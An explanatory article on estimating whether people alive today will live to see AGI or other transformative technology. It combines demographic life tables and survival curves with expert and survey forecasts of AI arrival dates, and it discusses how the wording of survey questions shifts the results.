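# Will people alive today see transformative technology arrive? How to reason about "in my lifetime"

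## What does "in my lifetime" ask?

A lifetime question is a forecasting question whose deadline is someone's death rather than a calendar date. People have asked such questions about flying machines, fusion power, Mars landings and a cure for cancer, and they now ask them about artificial intelligence. The largest concern transformative technology, meaning technology that changes life about as much as agriculture or the industrial revolution did. An answer depends on when the technology may arrive and how long the person has left to live. The second gets much less attention, although demographers know a good deal about it.

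The phrase "in my lifetime" also leaves open whose lifetime the speaker has in mind, what exactly has to happen before that life ends, and whether it might never happen. Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still give opposite answers because they have made different assumptions about these.

### Whose lifetime

Most people who ask whether something will happen "in my lifetime" are asking about their own lifespan. At today's average global death rates, a 60-year-old can expect to live until about 2048 and a 20-year-old until about 2083, so their deadlines are 35 years apart. Writers who say "in our lifetime" more often mean the lifetime of a typical person, who is young. The world's median age is 31, according to the Pew Research Center.

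"People alive today" is even looser. Taken literally, it includes babies born today, so the claim comes true if even one of them lives to see the event. At 2023 death rates, 7 of every 100,000 girls born in the United States would reach 110, according to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. Some babies born in 2026 should therefore live to 2136, which gives a prediction that people alive today will see a breakthrough more than a century to come true.

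Life expectancy also varies among newborns. Brookings' *Living into the 22nd century* (2020) estimated that a girl born in Singapore that January could expect to live more than 97 years, and a boy born in Sierra Leone 58.5. Some people who ask the question also want to be well enough to enjoy the technology, which shortens the deadline further. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's latest estimates put world life expectancy in 2023 at 73.3 years, but only 62.8 years in good health.

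### Which event, and whether it has to happen

The arrival of a technology can mean its first demonstration, the point when a firm puts it on sale, its use by most people, or the change it makes to daily life. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but flying became an ordinary way to travel only after the Second World War. Someone who was 50 in 1903 could truthfully say that the aeroplane had arrived in their lifetime without ever having been near one.

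The same problem applies to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work. If a laboratory first runs such a system in March and a person dies in April, whether that person lived to see AGI depends on whether a forecaster counts the demonstration or a changed economy. For older people, the answer can depend on the diffusion lag, which is the time between a technology's first working version and its wide use. A usable question therefore specifies an event that a stranger could check.

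A lifetime question allows, roughly, for the possibility that a hoped-for technology never arrives. The technology may turn out to be impossible or too expensive to be worth building, or people may stop working on it. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of this cannot express that belief if asked for the single year when the technology will arrive. In a lifetime question, "no" covers both "after I am dead" and "not at all". These are equivalent for the person asking, but anyone trying to learn about the technology from the answers needs to tell them apart, and a plain "no" doesn't show which one the respondent believes.

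### How long people have left

Demographers calculate the remaining years of life shown below from life tables, which list the chance of dying before the next birthday at each age. The world column comes from GeoRank, a statistics website that draws on the United Nations' tables for 2026, and the American columns come from the Social Security Administration, for 2023.

| Age now | World, both sexes | US men | US women |
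|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| 20 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| 40 | 38.8 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| 80 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.8 |

People often estimate how many years they have left by subtracting their age from life expectancy at birth, but for older people the result is much too low. A 60-year-old who does this with the world figure gets 13.8 years. The right number is 21.7 years, because a 60-year-old has already survived the risks of dying younger.

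These are all period figures. A period life table applies a single year's death rates to the rest of a person's life, so a woman of 40 is assumed to face the same risk at 80 as an 80-year-old does now. A cohort life table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates that demographers expect when those people reach each age. In May 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics illustrated the difference with imaginary twins born in 2000. The sister, now 26, can expect to live another 58.0 years on the period basis and 62.6 on the cohort basis. Her brother can expect 54.3 years on the period basis and 59.2 on the cohort basis.

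The cohort table suits a lifetime question better because the person asking will live under the death rates of the coming decades, not just those of 2026. The two measures moved in opposite directions during the pandemic. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026), compiled for the US Social Security Administration, reports that period life expectancy at birth fell from 78.7 years in 2019 to 76.3 in 2021, while cohort life expectancy rose slightly, from 83.8 to 83.9. The period drop was no reason to expect babies born in 2021 to die two years sooner than those born in 2019, because it assumed that pandemic death rates would last their whole lives.

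Past data are also a reason to use the cohort table. At 1940 death rates, Americans born that year would have lived an average of 63.5 years. Using the death rates they actually experienced, and projections for those still living, the average is 73.2. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the Office for National Statistics finds a gap of around 8 to 10 years between the two measures.

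How much this matters depends on age. For an American born in 2026, the two methods give 78.9 and 84.3 years, a difference of more than five years. For an American who turns 65 in 2026, Bye and colleagues calculate 19.7 and 20.5 further years, a difference of less than one. Either method therefore works for a pensioner, but the period method is unsuitable for estimating how long a baby will live.

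Cohort figures depend on a guess about future medicine and living conditions. The British projections assume that death rates at most ages will eventually fall by 1.1 per cent a year, which gives girls born in 2024 an average lifespan of 90.2 years. The Office for National Statistics gets 87.1 years if the rates fall by 0.5 per cent a year, and 94.0 years if they fall by 1.9 per cent. This range of about seven years is fairly small compared with the range in most forecasts of when a new technology will arrive.

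About 6.35 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025 are projected to still be alive in 2050. This estimate uses the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the current edition of the standard population tables. Its central projection for 2050 is 9.6 billion people, according to the Population Institute's summary (2025), and Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives 3.25 billion of them as under 25. Subtracting that group leaves the people aged 25 or over in the middle of 2050, all of whom were already alive in the middle of 2025.

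The estimate for 2075 is rougher. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, projects that people aged 65 and over will make up 20.7 per cent of the world's population in 2074. In a world of a little over 10 billion, that is about 2.1 billion people, all of them alive today. There were also 2.0 billion children under 15 in 2025. At present death rates, about 88 per cent of them should live to 2075, when they will be between 50 and 64. Together, the two groups come to about 3.9 billion people.

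Global Issues' *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025) puts the share of people aged 80 and over in 2100 at 9.3 per cent, or roughly 950 million people born by 2020. Brookings estimated more than 900 million from different cohort projections. If two thirds of the children born between 2020 and 2025 also live to 2100, about the share Brookings expected for the newborns of 2020, the total rises to some 1.4 billion.

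| Year | Survivors from the population of 2025 | Share | Age of a baby born in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 6.35 billion | about 77% | 24 |
| 2075 | 3.9 billion | a little under half | 49 |
| 2100 | 1.4 billion | about one in six | 74 |

So most people now living would be alive to see a technology that arrives in 2050, but most would die before one that arrives in 2100. A forecast for "this century" is close to a forecast for a newborn's lifetime, because a baby born in 2026 turns 74 in 2100, almost exactly the world's period life expectancy at birth. For babies in rich countries, the century ends somewhat too early. An American baby's cohort life expectancy of 84.3 years, for example, extends to 2110.

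### The forecaster's vocabulary

A survival curve gives the chance that a person of a given age will still be alive in each later year, so it shows how widely ages at death vary, which an average lifespan does not. By GeoRank's figures, a 30-year-old at the world's present death rates has an 88.6 per cent chance of being alive at 60, in 2056. The chance drops to 75.6 per cent at 70, 52.2 per cent at 80, 19.5 per cent at 90 and 1.5 per cent at 100. The average age at death for these 30-year-olds is 78, yet more than half reach 80, because a minority who die young pull the average down.

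The technology also needs its own curve, called an arrival distribution. This is the set of probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, that a forecaster gives to each possible arrival date, including "never". Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 15 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2040, 25 per cent from 2041 to 2060, 20 per cent from 2061 to 2100 and 10 per cent after that, with a 30 per cent chance that it never arrives.

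Newspapers seldom print such a list. They print a median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, and that date depends heavily on how "never" is handled. If the forecaster spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers, the chance reaches 50 per cent at the end of 2080. But many surveys and forecasting sites report a conditional median, which is the middle date given that the event happens at all, or happens before some cut-off. If we exclude the 30 per cent for never, the median falls at the end of 2056. If we count only arrivals by 2100, it falls at the end of 2052. The headline date can therefore differ by as much as 28 years with no change in the forecaster's beliefs. If the forecaster had put 60 per cent on never, there would be no plain median, because the chance of arrival would never reach one half, but both conditional medians would still exist and would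 look just as certain.

A hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In the Social Security Administration's life table, for example, a woman's chance of dying within the year is 0.16 per cent at 40, 4.1 per cent at 80 and 33 per cent at 100. The same measure works for technological breakthroughs. If a breakthrough has a hazard of 2 per cent every year, its chance of arriving is a little over 18 per cent within ten years, about 50 per cent within 34 years and 64 per cent within 50 years. The 50-year figure is less than 50 times 2 per cent because each year's 2 per cent applies only to the cases in which the breakthrough has not already come. If the hazard stays at 2 per cent forever, the chance of arrival approaches 100 per cent, so a forecaster who thinks the breakthrough may never come has to assume that the hazard falls towards zero over time.

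### A different deadline for every respondent

A fixed-date question has the same deadline for everyone, such as "by 2050", but the deadline in a lifetime question depends on whose lifetime is meant. Suppose a 70-year-old, a 45-year-old and the parent of a newborn all accept the arrival distribution above. Based on the world average for remaining years of life at each age, the 70-year-old would die in about 2040, the 45-year-old in about 2060 and the child in about 2100. Using those dates as a shortcut (a proper calculation weighs every possible year of death), the 70-year-old should give a 15 per cent chance of living to see the invention, the 45-year-old should give 40 per cent, and the parent should give 60 per cent for the child. A pollster who saw only these answers might think the old were pessimistic about technology and the young enthusiastic, even though all three respondents have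 the same view of when it will arrive.

Age also makes polls harder to compare. A country with an older population will tend to have a lower share of "yes" answers than a younger country with the same beliefs about when the technology will arrive, and the same goes for a panel of senior scientists compared with a class of students. If a pollster asks the same people again ten years later, most will expect to die in about the same year as before but will have ten fewer years left, so their forecasts may have changed even if their answers haven't.

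Fixed-date questions are also easier to score. Anyone can check forecasts about 2050 on the first day of 2051, whereas a lifetime question resolves to "no" only when the respondent dies. A full probability distribution over arrival dates can also be combined with a life table to work out the lifetime chance for a person of any age. It is much harder to infer a date from a bare "yes, in my lifetime", because without the speaker's age even the decade they had in mind is hard to recover.

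## How is the chance of living to see it worked out?

To work out the chance that someone lives to see a technology, take each future year and multiply the chance that the technology arrives in that year by the chance that the person is alive then. Add up the products for all the years. The total is the lifetime probability:

P(a) = Σ p(t) × S(a, t), for t = 2027, 2028, 2029 and so on

P(a) is the lifetime probability for a person now aged a. The letter t is a calendar year, and Σ means "add up the terms for all the years". p(t) is the chance, judged from today, that the technology arrives in year t. S(a, t) is the chance that a person aged a today is alive in year t, which comes from a survival curve.

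The chances for each year can be added because a technology first arrives only once, so arrival in 2040 rules out arrival in 2041. Multiplying the chance of arrival by the chance of survival is correct only if arrival and lifespan are independent, meaning that knowing the arrival date wouldn't change your estimate of how long this person will live. They aren't independent if the technology itself lengthens or shortens lives.

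The yearly chances p(t) add up to the forecaster's total chance of arrival, which is below 100 per cent if the forecaster thinks the technology might never arrive. A lifetime probability cannot exceed that total, however young the person is. The yearly chance p(t) also differs from a hazard. For example, if a breakthrough has a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year, p(t) is 2 per cent in the first year, 1.96 per cent in the second and 1.92 per cent in the third.

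### The expert panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and includes members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, usually called LEAP. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI.

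Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happens. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

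A footnote to the same summary defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill and sets no limit on cost, and the summary does not explain the difference. The two-part definition is safer to use when interpreting the forecasts because it appears directly beside them.

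The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel will reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it will happen by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events, also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates are conditional on the event happening before 2100. The formula uses overall chances, so each conditional figure has to be multiplied by 0.8.

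| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of arrival is 40 per cent by 2050 and reaches 50 per cent about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The remaining 20 per cent covers arrival after 2099 and no arrival at all.

### The result at four ages

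*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the American death rates of 2024 to the whole lives of an imaginary 100,000 newborns. Of these, 98,950 reach age 20 and 43,776 reach 85. A 20-year-old's chance of reaching 85 is therefore 43,776 divided by 98,950, or 44.2 per cent.

The panel's dates divide the years to 2099 into four periods, each with a 20 per cent chance that the technology will arrive during it. The calculation below spreads each period's chance evenly over its years. To keep the ages simple, it also assumes that everyone has a birthday on 1 January 2027.

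A 60-year-old would be 73 when the period from 2040 to 2050 starts and 84 when it ends. In the life table, the original 100,000 newborns live a total of 681,013 years between those two birthdays. Dividing by the 11 years of the period gives an average of 61,910 people alive. Since 88,595 of the newborns reached 60, the 60-year-old's average chance of being alive during the period is 61,910 divided by 88,595, or 69.9 per cent. Multiplying this by the 20 per cent chance that the technology arrives during the period gives 14 percentage points, which are added to the lifetime probability.

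The age columns show the average chance of being alive in each period, and the bottom row shows the result.

| AGI arrives in | Chance of arrival | Age 20 now | Age 40 now | Age 60 now | Age 80 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 20% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 92.6% | 64.5% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 69.9% | 8.8% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 93.9% | 77.9% | 25.0% | 0.1% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 63.0% | 18.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
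| **Lifetime probability** | | **70.8%** | **57.5%** | **37.5%** | **14.7%** |

Given these dates, an American younger than about 48 is more likely than not to live to see AGI. A newborn's chance is 77 per cent, close to the maximum of 80 per cent. At 60, a man's chance is about 35 per cent and a woman's is just under 40 per cent.

Interpolating between the previous section's survivor numbers for 2050, 2075 and 2100 gives a rougher estimate for the world as a whole. If the panel's median dates are right, people alive today have, on average, about a 57 per cent chance of living to see AGI.

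### How much the assumptions matter

The panel gave no dates between 2065 and 2100, so spreading the probability evenly over those 34 years is a guess. A 20-year-old's lifetime probability would be 76 per cent if all of that 20 per cent fell in 2066 and 62 per cent if it all fell in 2099, though neither extreme is plausible. A constant hazard after 2065, which puts somewhat more of the probability in the earlier years, gives 71.6 per cent, less than a point above the even spread. The choice hardly matters for a 60-year-old, because so few people who are 60 now will be alive after 2065.

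Older people's results depend more on how likely AGI is to arrive in the next few years. Under the even spread, AGI is as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2039. If the chance instead rises steadily from almost zero in 2027, an 80-year-old's probability of living to see AGI falls from 14.7 to about 12 per cent.

Arrivals after 2099 add little at any of these four ages. A 20-year-old has a 16 per cent chance of reaching 93, their age at the start of 2100. Even if the panel's remaining 20 per cent all fell in 2100, the 20-year-old's chance of living to see the technology would rise by only about three percentage points.

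The American table is also a period table. The Social Security Administration's *Cohort Life Tables*, which run to 2100, are better for a careful personal estimate, but using them changes the result only modestly. Suppose a 20-year-old's survival curve after 2065 ran four years behind the American period table, which is close to the gap between the two methods for 26-year-old Britons. The lifetime probability would rise by less than two percentage points.

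The wording of the panel's question could matter more. The panel's dates are for when a majority of panelists agree that AGI exists, and experts may take time to agree. If a qualifying system went on sale three years before most of them accepted it, the dates would be three years too late for someone who cares about the system itself. A 60-year-old's chance of living to see it would then be nearly 42 per cent instead of 37.5.

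Another weakness is that "the median expert" is a composite. The 80 per cent and the three dates are medians of separate answers, and perhaps no panelist holds all four views. Medians can also hide disagreement that affects the result. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035, another is sure of 2055 and a third is sure it will never come. The median date is 2055, and a person now aged 60 has a 35 per cent chance of being alive then. But if that person's chance of living to see AGI is worked out separately for each expert, the results are 90, 35 and 0 per cent, which average 42 per cent.

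Averaging the experts' full arrival distributions before using the formula would also give 42 per cent, because the formula only multiplies each year's probability by a fixed chance of survival and adds the results. Taking the median before using the formula can give a different answer from taking it afterwards. With the individual forecasts in hand, it is therefore better to average the probabilities for each year and use the median only for the headline.

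### The same calculation with nearer dates

Expert forecasts may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. This is a good reason to repeat the calculation with earlier dates for AGI, though it doesn't show that the panel's date is wrong.

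In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. This definition is looser than the panel's. It has no cost limit, the system need not be on sale, and no panel has to agree that it exists.

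These are already overall chances, so they need no conversion. The calculation puts the first 25 per cent in 2027, spreads the next 25 per cent evenly over 2028 to 2034, and spreads another 25 per cent evenly over 2035 to 2045. Alexander gives no dates for the last 25 per cent, which partly allows for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". One column below therefore leaves out any chance after 2045, so its figures are minimums. Another spreads the last 25 per cent evenly over 2046 to 2099, on the assumption that AGI is certain to arrive by the end of 2099.

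| Age now | Panel's dates | Alexander's dates, nothing after 2045 | Alexander's dates, the rest by 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.8% | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| 40 | 57.5% | 73.6% | 84.0% |
| 60 | 37.5% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| 80 | 14.7% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

Age matters much less when most of the probability falls on early dates. On the panel's dates, a 60-year-old is about half as likely as a 20-year-old to live to see transformative technology. On Alexander's dates, the 60-year-old's chance is 93 per cent of the 20-year-old's if arrival after 2045 is not counted, and 78 per cent if the remaining probability falls between then and 2099. At 2024 death rates, 91 per cent of 60-year-olds will still be alive at the start of 2035, so most will live through the years in which Alexander expects AGI.

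The change of dates also raises the chance far more for the old than for the young. An 80-year-old's chance more than triples, from 15 to 50 per cent, while a 20-year-old's minimum is only about four percentage points above the figure from the panel's dates. A 20-year-old would probably be alive for either set of dates, so their chance depends mostly on whether AGI arrives this century at all. But part of the difference between the columns comes from Alexander's looser definition rather than from greater optimism about the same event.

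Alexander's dates are conditional on no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Yet in the same essay he gives a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI, and he estimates that a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. Some of that 40 per cent covers pauses that begin after AGI arrives, so subtracting all of it would be wrong.

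Suppose there is a one in five chance that a pause delays all of Alexander's dates by 30 years. An 80-year-old's chance drops from 50 to 40 per cent, because someone that age is unlikely to outlive the delay. A 20-year-old's chance drops by only about one percentage point.

### Where people go wrong

Comparing the median arrival date with a person's life expectancy can give a misleading yes or no. At 2024 death rates, a 55-year-old American can expect to live until about 2054 and a 65-year-old until about 2046. Measured against the panel's headline date of 2050, the answer would be "yes" for the 55-year-old and "no" for the 65-year-old. But their chances of living to see the technology arrive are 43 and 32 per cent, so the ten-year age gap makes a moderate difference and both are more likely not to see it.

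The comparison fails because each date stands for a wide range of possible dates. At 2024 death rates, 12 per cent of Americans who are now 60 would die before 70, and 29 per cent would reach 90. The Social Security Administration (2016) noted that public life-expectancy calculators typically give only summary figures, such as the average number of years left, and not the chance of dying at each age. A user who gets a single number can easily treat it as a deadline.

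The shortcut from the previous section works better and needs only the same average. It takes the overall chance of arrival by the year the person can expect to die. With the panel's dates, it gives 72, 61, 39 and 14 per cent for ages 20, 40, 60 and 80, all within four points of the full calculation. The shortcut is less accurate when nearly all the probability falls before the expected year of death, because it ignores the risk of dying early. With Alexander's dates and no arrivals counted after 2045, it gives a 60-year-old a 75 per cent chance, while the full calculation gives 69.

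Another mistake is to drop the "never" share, which for the panel is the 20 per cent chance of no agreement before 2100. Putting the conditional percentages straight into the formula means assuming that AGI is certain to arrive this century, which makes every result too high by a quarter. In percentage points, the error is largest for the young. A 20-year-old's lifetime probability becomes 88.5 per cent instead of 70.8, while an 80-year-old's becomes 18.3 per cent instead of 14.7.

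People also read a conditional median as an overall one. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" sounds like an even chance by that year, but the panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that is 40 per cent by 2050. The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 50 per cent divided by the total chance of arrival. For the panel, 50 divided by 80 is 62.5 per cent, which falls halfway between the dates for 50 and 75 per cent. With the same conditional dates but only a 60 per cent chance of arrival before 2100, the overall median would be about 2077.

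## What have experts forecast, and how much did the wording matter?

Lifetime calculations usually take their dates from surveys of experts, and a small change of wording can move those dates by decades. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reported the main dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers thought there was a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50 per cent date was 2098.

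A 20-year-old today can expect to live until about 2083, well after 2042 but 15 years before 2098. Only the very young can expect to live past both dates, since even a baby born this year would be 72 in 2098.

### Fifty years of surveys

In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked several dozen computer scientists when machines would match adult human intelligence. The middle answer was about 50 years, or the early 2020s.

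Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. But only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Others came from a specialist community trying to build general intelligence, and people who choose that work may be inclined to predict early dates.

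The AI Impacts surveys use a broader group. For the 2016 survey, the organisers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the list to six conferences and journals and invited about 20,000 people.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
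|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The date for tasks is now 19 years earlier than it was in 2016. Since eight years passed between the first survey and the latest, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. (Portfolio gives the 2022 date as 2059, while AI Impacts' later paper implies 2060.)

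The date for occupations at first moved the other way, becoming 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the date for tasks hardly changed. A reader trying to judge whether researchers had become more or less confident about AI over those six years would have reached a different conclusion from each question.

### A date or a probability

AI Impacts also varies how it asks about timing. It randomly assigns some respondents to name the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of happening, such as 10 per cent, and others to give the probability that it will happen by a given year. It calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings.

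As a group, the researchers gave inconsistent forecasts when the question was worded differently. In the 2016 survey, some were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task, and their median answer was 40 years. Others were asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was only 30 per cent. The headline dates combine the two groups.

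This matters for lifetime questions because "will you live to see it?" is much closer to the fixed-years framing, in which experts estimate the probability that the technology arrives by a deadline. An expert with 40 years left to live might name a date within their lifetime if asked when the technology will come, but still say "probably not" if asked whether they will see it.

### Tasks or occupations

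The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. AI Impacts uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" comes when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 wave, reports that respondents to the occupations question were instructed to think about what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore anything that depends on being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

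In 2023, the 50 per cent date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A person who was 20 that year would be 44 at the earlier date and 113 at the later one. On a plain reading, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected to have machines better than people at everything, including AI research, and then do little with them for generations. Probably few did. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to either the tasks question or the occupations question, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. The random assignment also means the 69-year gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups.

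AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suggests that the questions' definitions and format may contribute. One difference is that the occupations group first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Imagining a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Respondents may also have thought about when society would let machines do these jobs, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

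The two groups were much closer on how early full automation might come. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 10 per cent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a difference of only ten years. So the wording mainly affected how long people thought the wait might be if progress was slow. Those later dates matter far more to a 20-year-old than to an 80-year-old.

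### How much of human work counts

Surveys also differ in how much human work machines must be able to do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that AI could automate. The median forecast was an even chance of automating 90 per cent of tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent therefore doubled the forecast time. Somebody who was 50 at the time could expect to see the first milestone but probably not the second.

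Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), using an easier standard than AI Impacts. Machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. In its notes on the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with its own, because the wording had changed and earlier results had shown how much wording matters.

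Under a looser definition, some researchers can even conclude that AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already existed. Another 24.3 per cent expected one within two years, and 19.4 per cent in three to five, so about two thirds thought it already existed or would within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a much stricter definition and gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2039. The Cybernews sample is small and the two groups differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

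### One estimate from two questions

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers as forecasts of a single event, when automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible. The combined estimate gives a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2073, which falls between the two published dates.

Each respondent gave only a few points, such as the years with a 10 and a 50 per cent chance. Adamczewski fitted a probability curve to each person's points and then combined the curves. This method assumes that the curve's shape is about right where a respondent gave no points, which matters most for distant dates. It also assumes that both groups were forecasting the same thing, so their disagreement is uncertainty about one date. Someone who thinks the tasks group understood the question better should prefer a date closer to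 2047, and someone who thinks the mention of real jobs made people more careful should prefer one closer to 2116.

Adamczewski recommends quoting a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103, rather than a median year alone. Someone who is 20 now would be 42 in 2048 and 97 in 2103. No one has published a similar combined estimate for the 2024 wave, but both of its dates are earlier, so a combined date would probably be earlier too.

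### What the panel expects by 2040

AI Impacts surveys a new set of respondents each time, but the Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same people, so it can track how individuals change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked its panel to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a technology "of the century"), agriculture at level 9 (a technology "of the millennium"), and the rise of humans at level 10.

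Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 per cent. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

These averages hide changes in both directions. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one, and the other 74 per cent stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

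Level 9 is roughly what "transformative" means in a lifetime question. In 2026 the experts on average gave AI a 24 per cent chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11 per cent chance of being at level 10, or 35 per cent in total. The same panel's median dates imply only a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Part of the difference may be that one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. The answers are also compatible, because AI could change life as much as agriculture did before it beats nearly all professionals at nearly everything they do.

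### A share of votes is not a probability

In November 2025 the panel's results prompted a dispute about wording. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks and develop new cancer cures. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance.

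The panelists had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress, according to the survey text quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a discussion forum post. An answer of 23 per cent is therefore a forecast of a scenario's share of the vote, not its probability. Similarly, a candidate predicted to win 55 per cent of the vote could easily have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

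Suppose one panelist is certain that 23 of every 100 colleagues will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both expect "rapid" to get 23 per cent of the vote on average, but the first sees no chance of progress so clearly rapid that most of the panel will choose it, while the second sees a 23 per cent chance.

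The institute has since corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal discussed the error with the institute and published a detailed account of it after the correction. The forecasts did not change, but they cannot be used as probabilities in a lifetime calculation.

The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents estimate the chance that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote.

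### Who answers

In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, down from 15 per cent in 2023. It kept 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's dangers might have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

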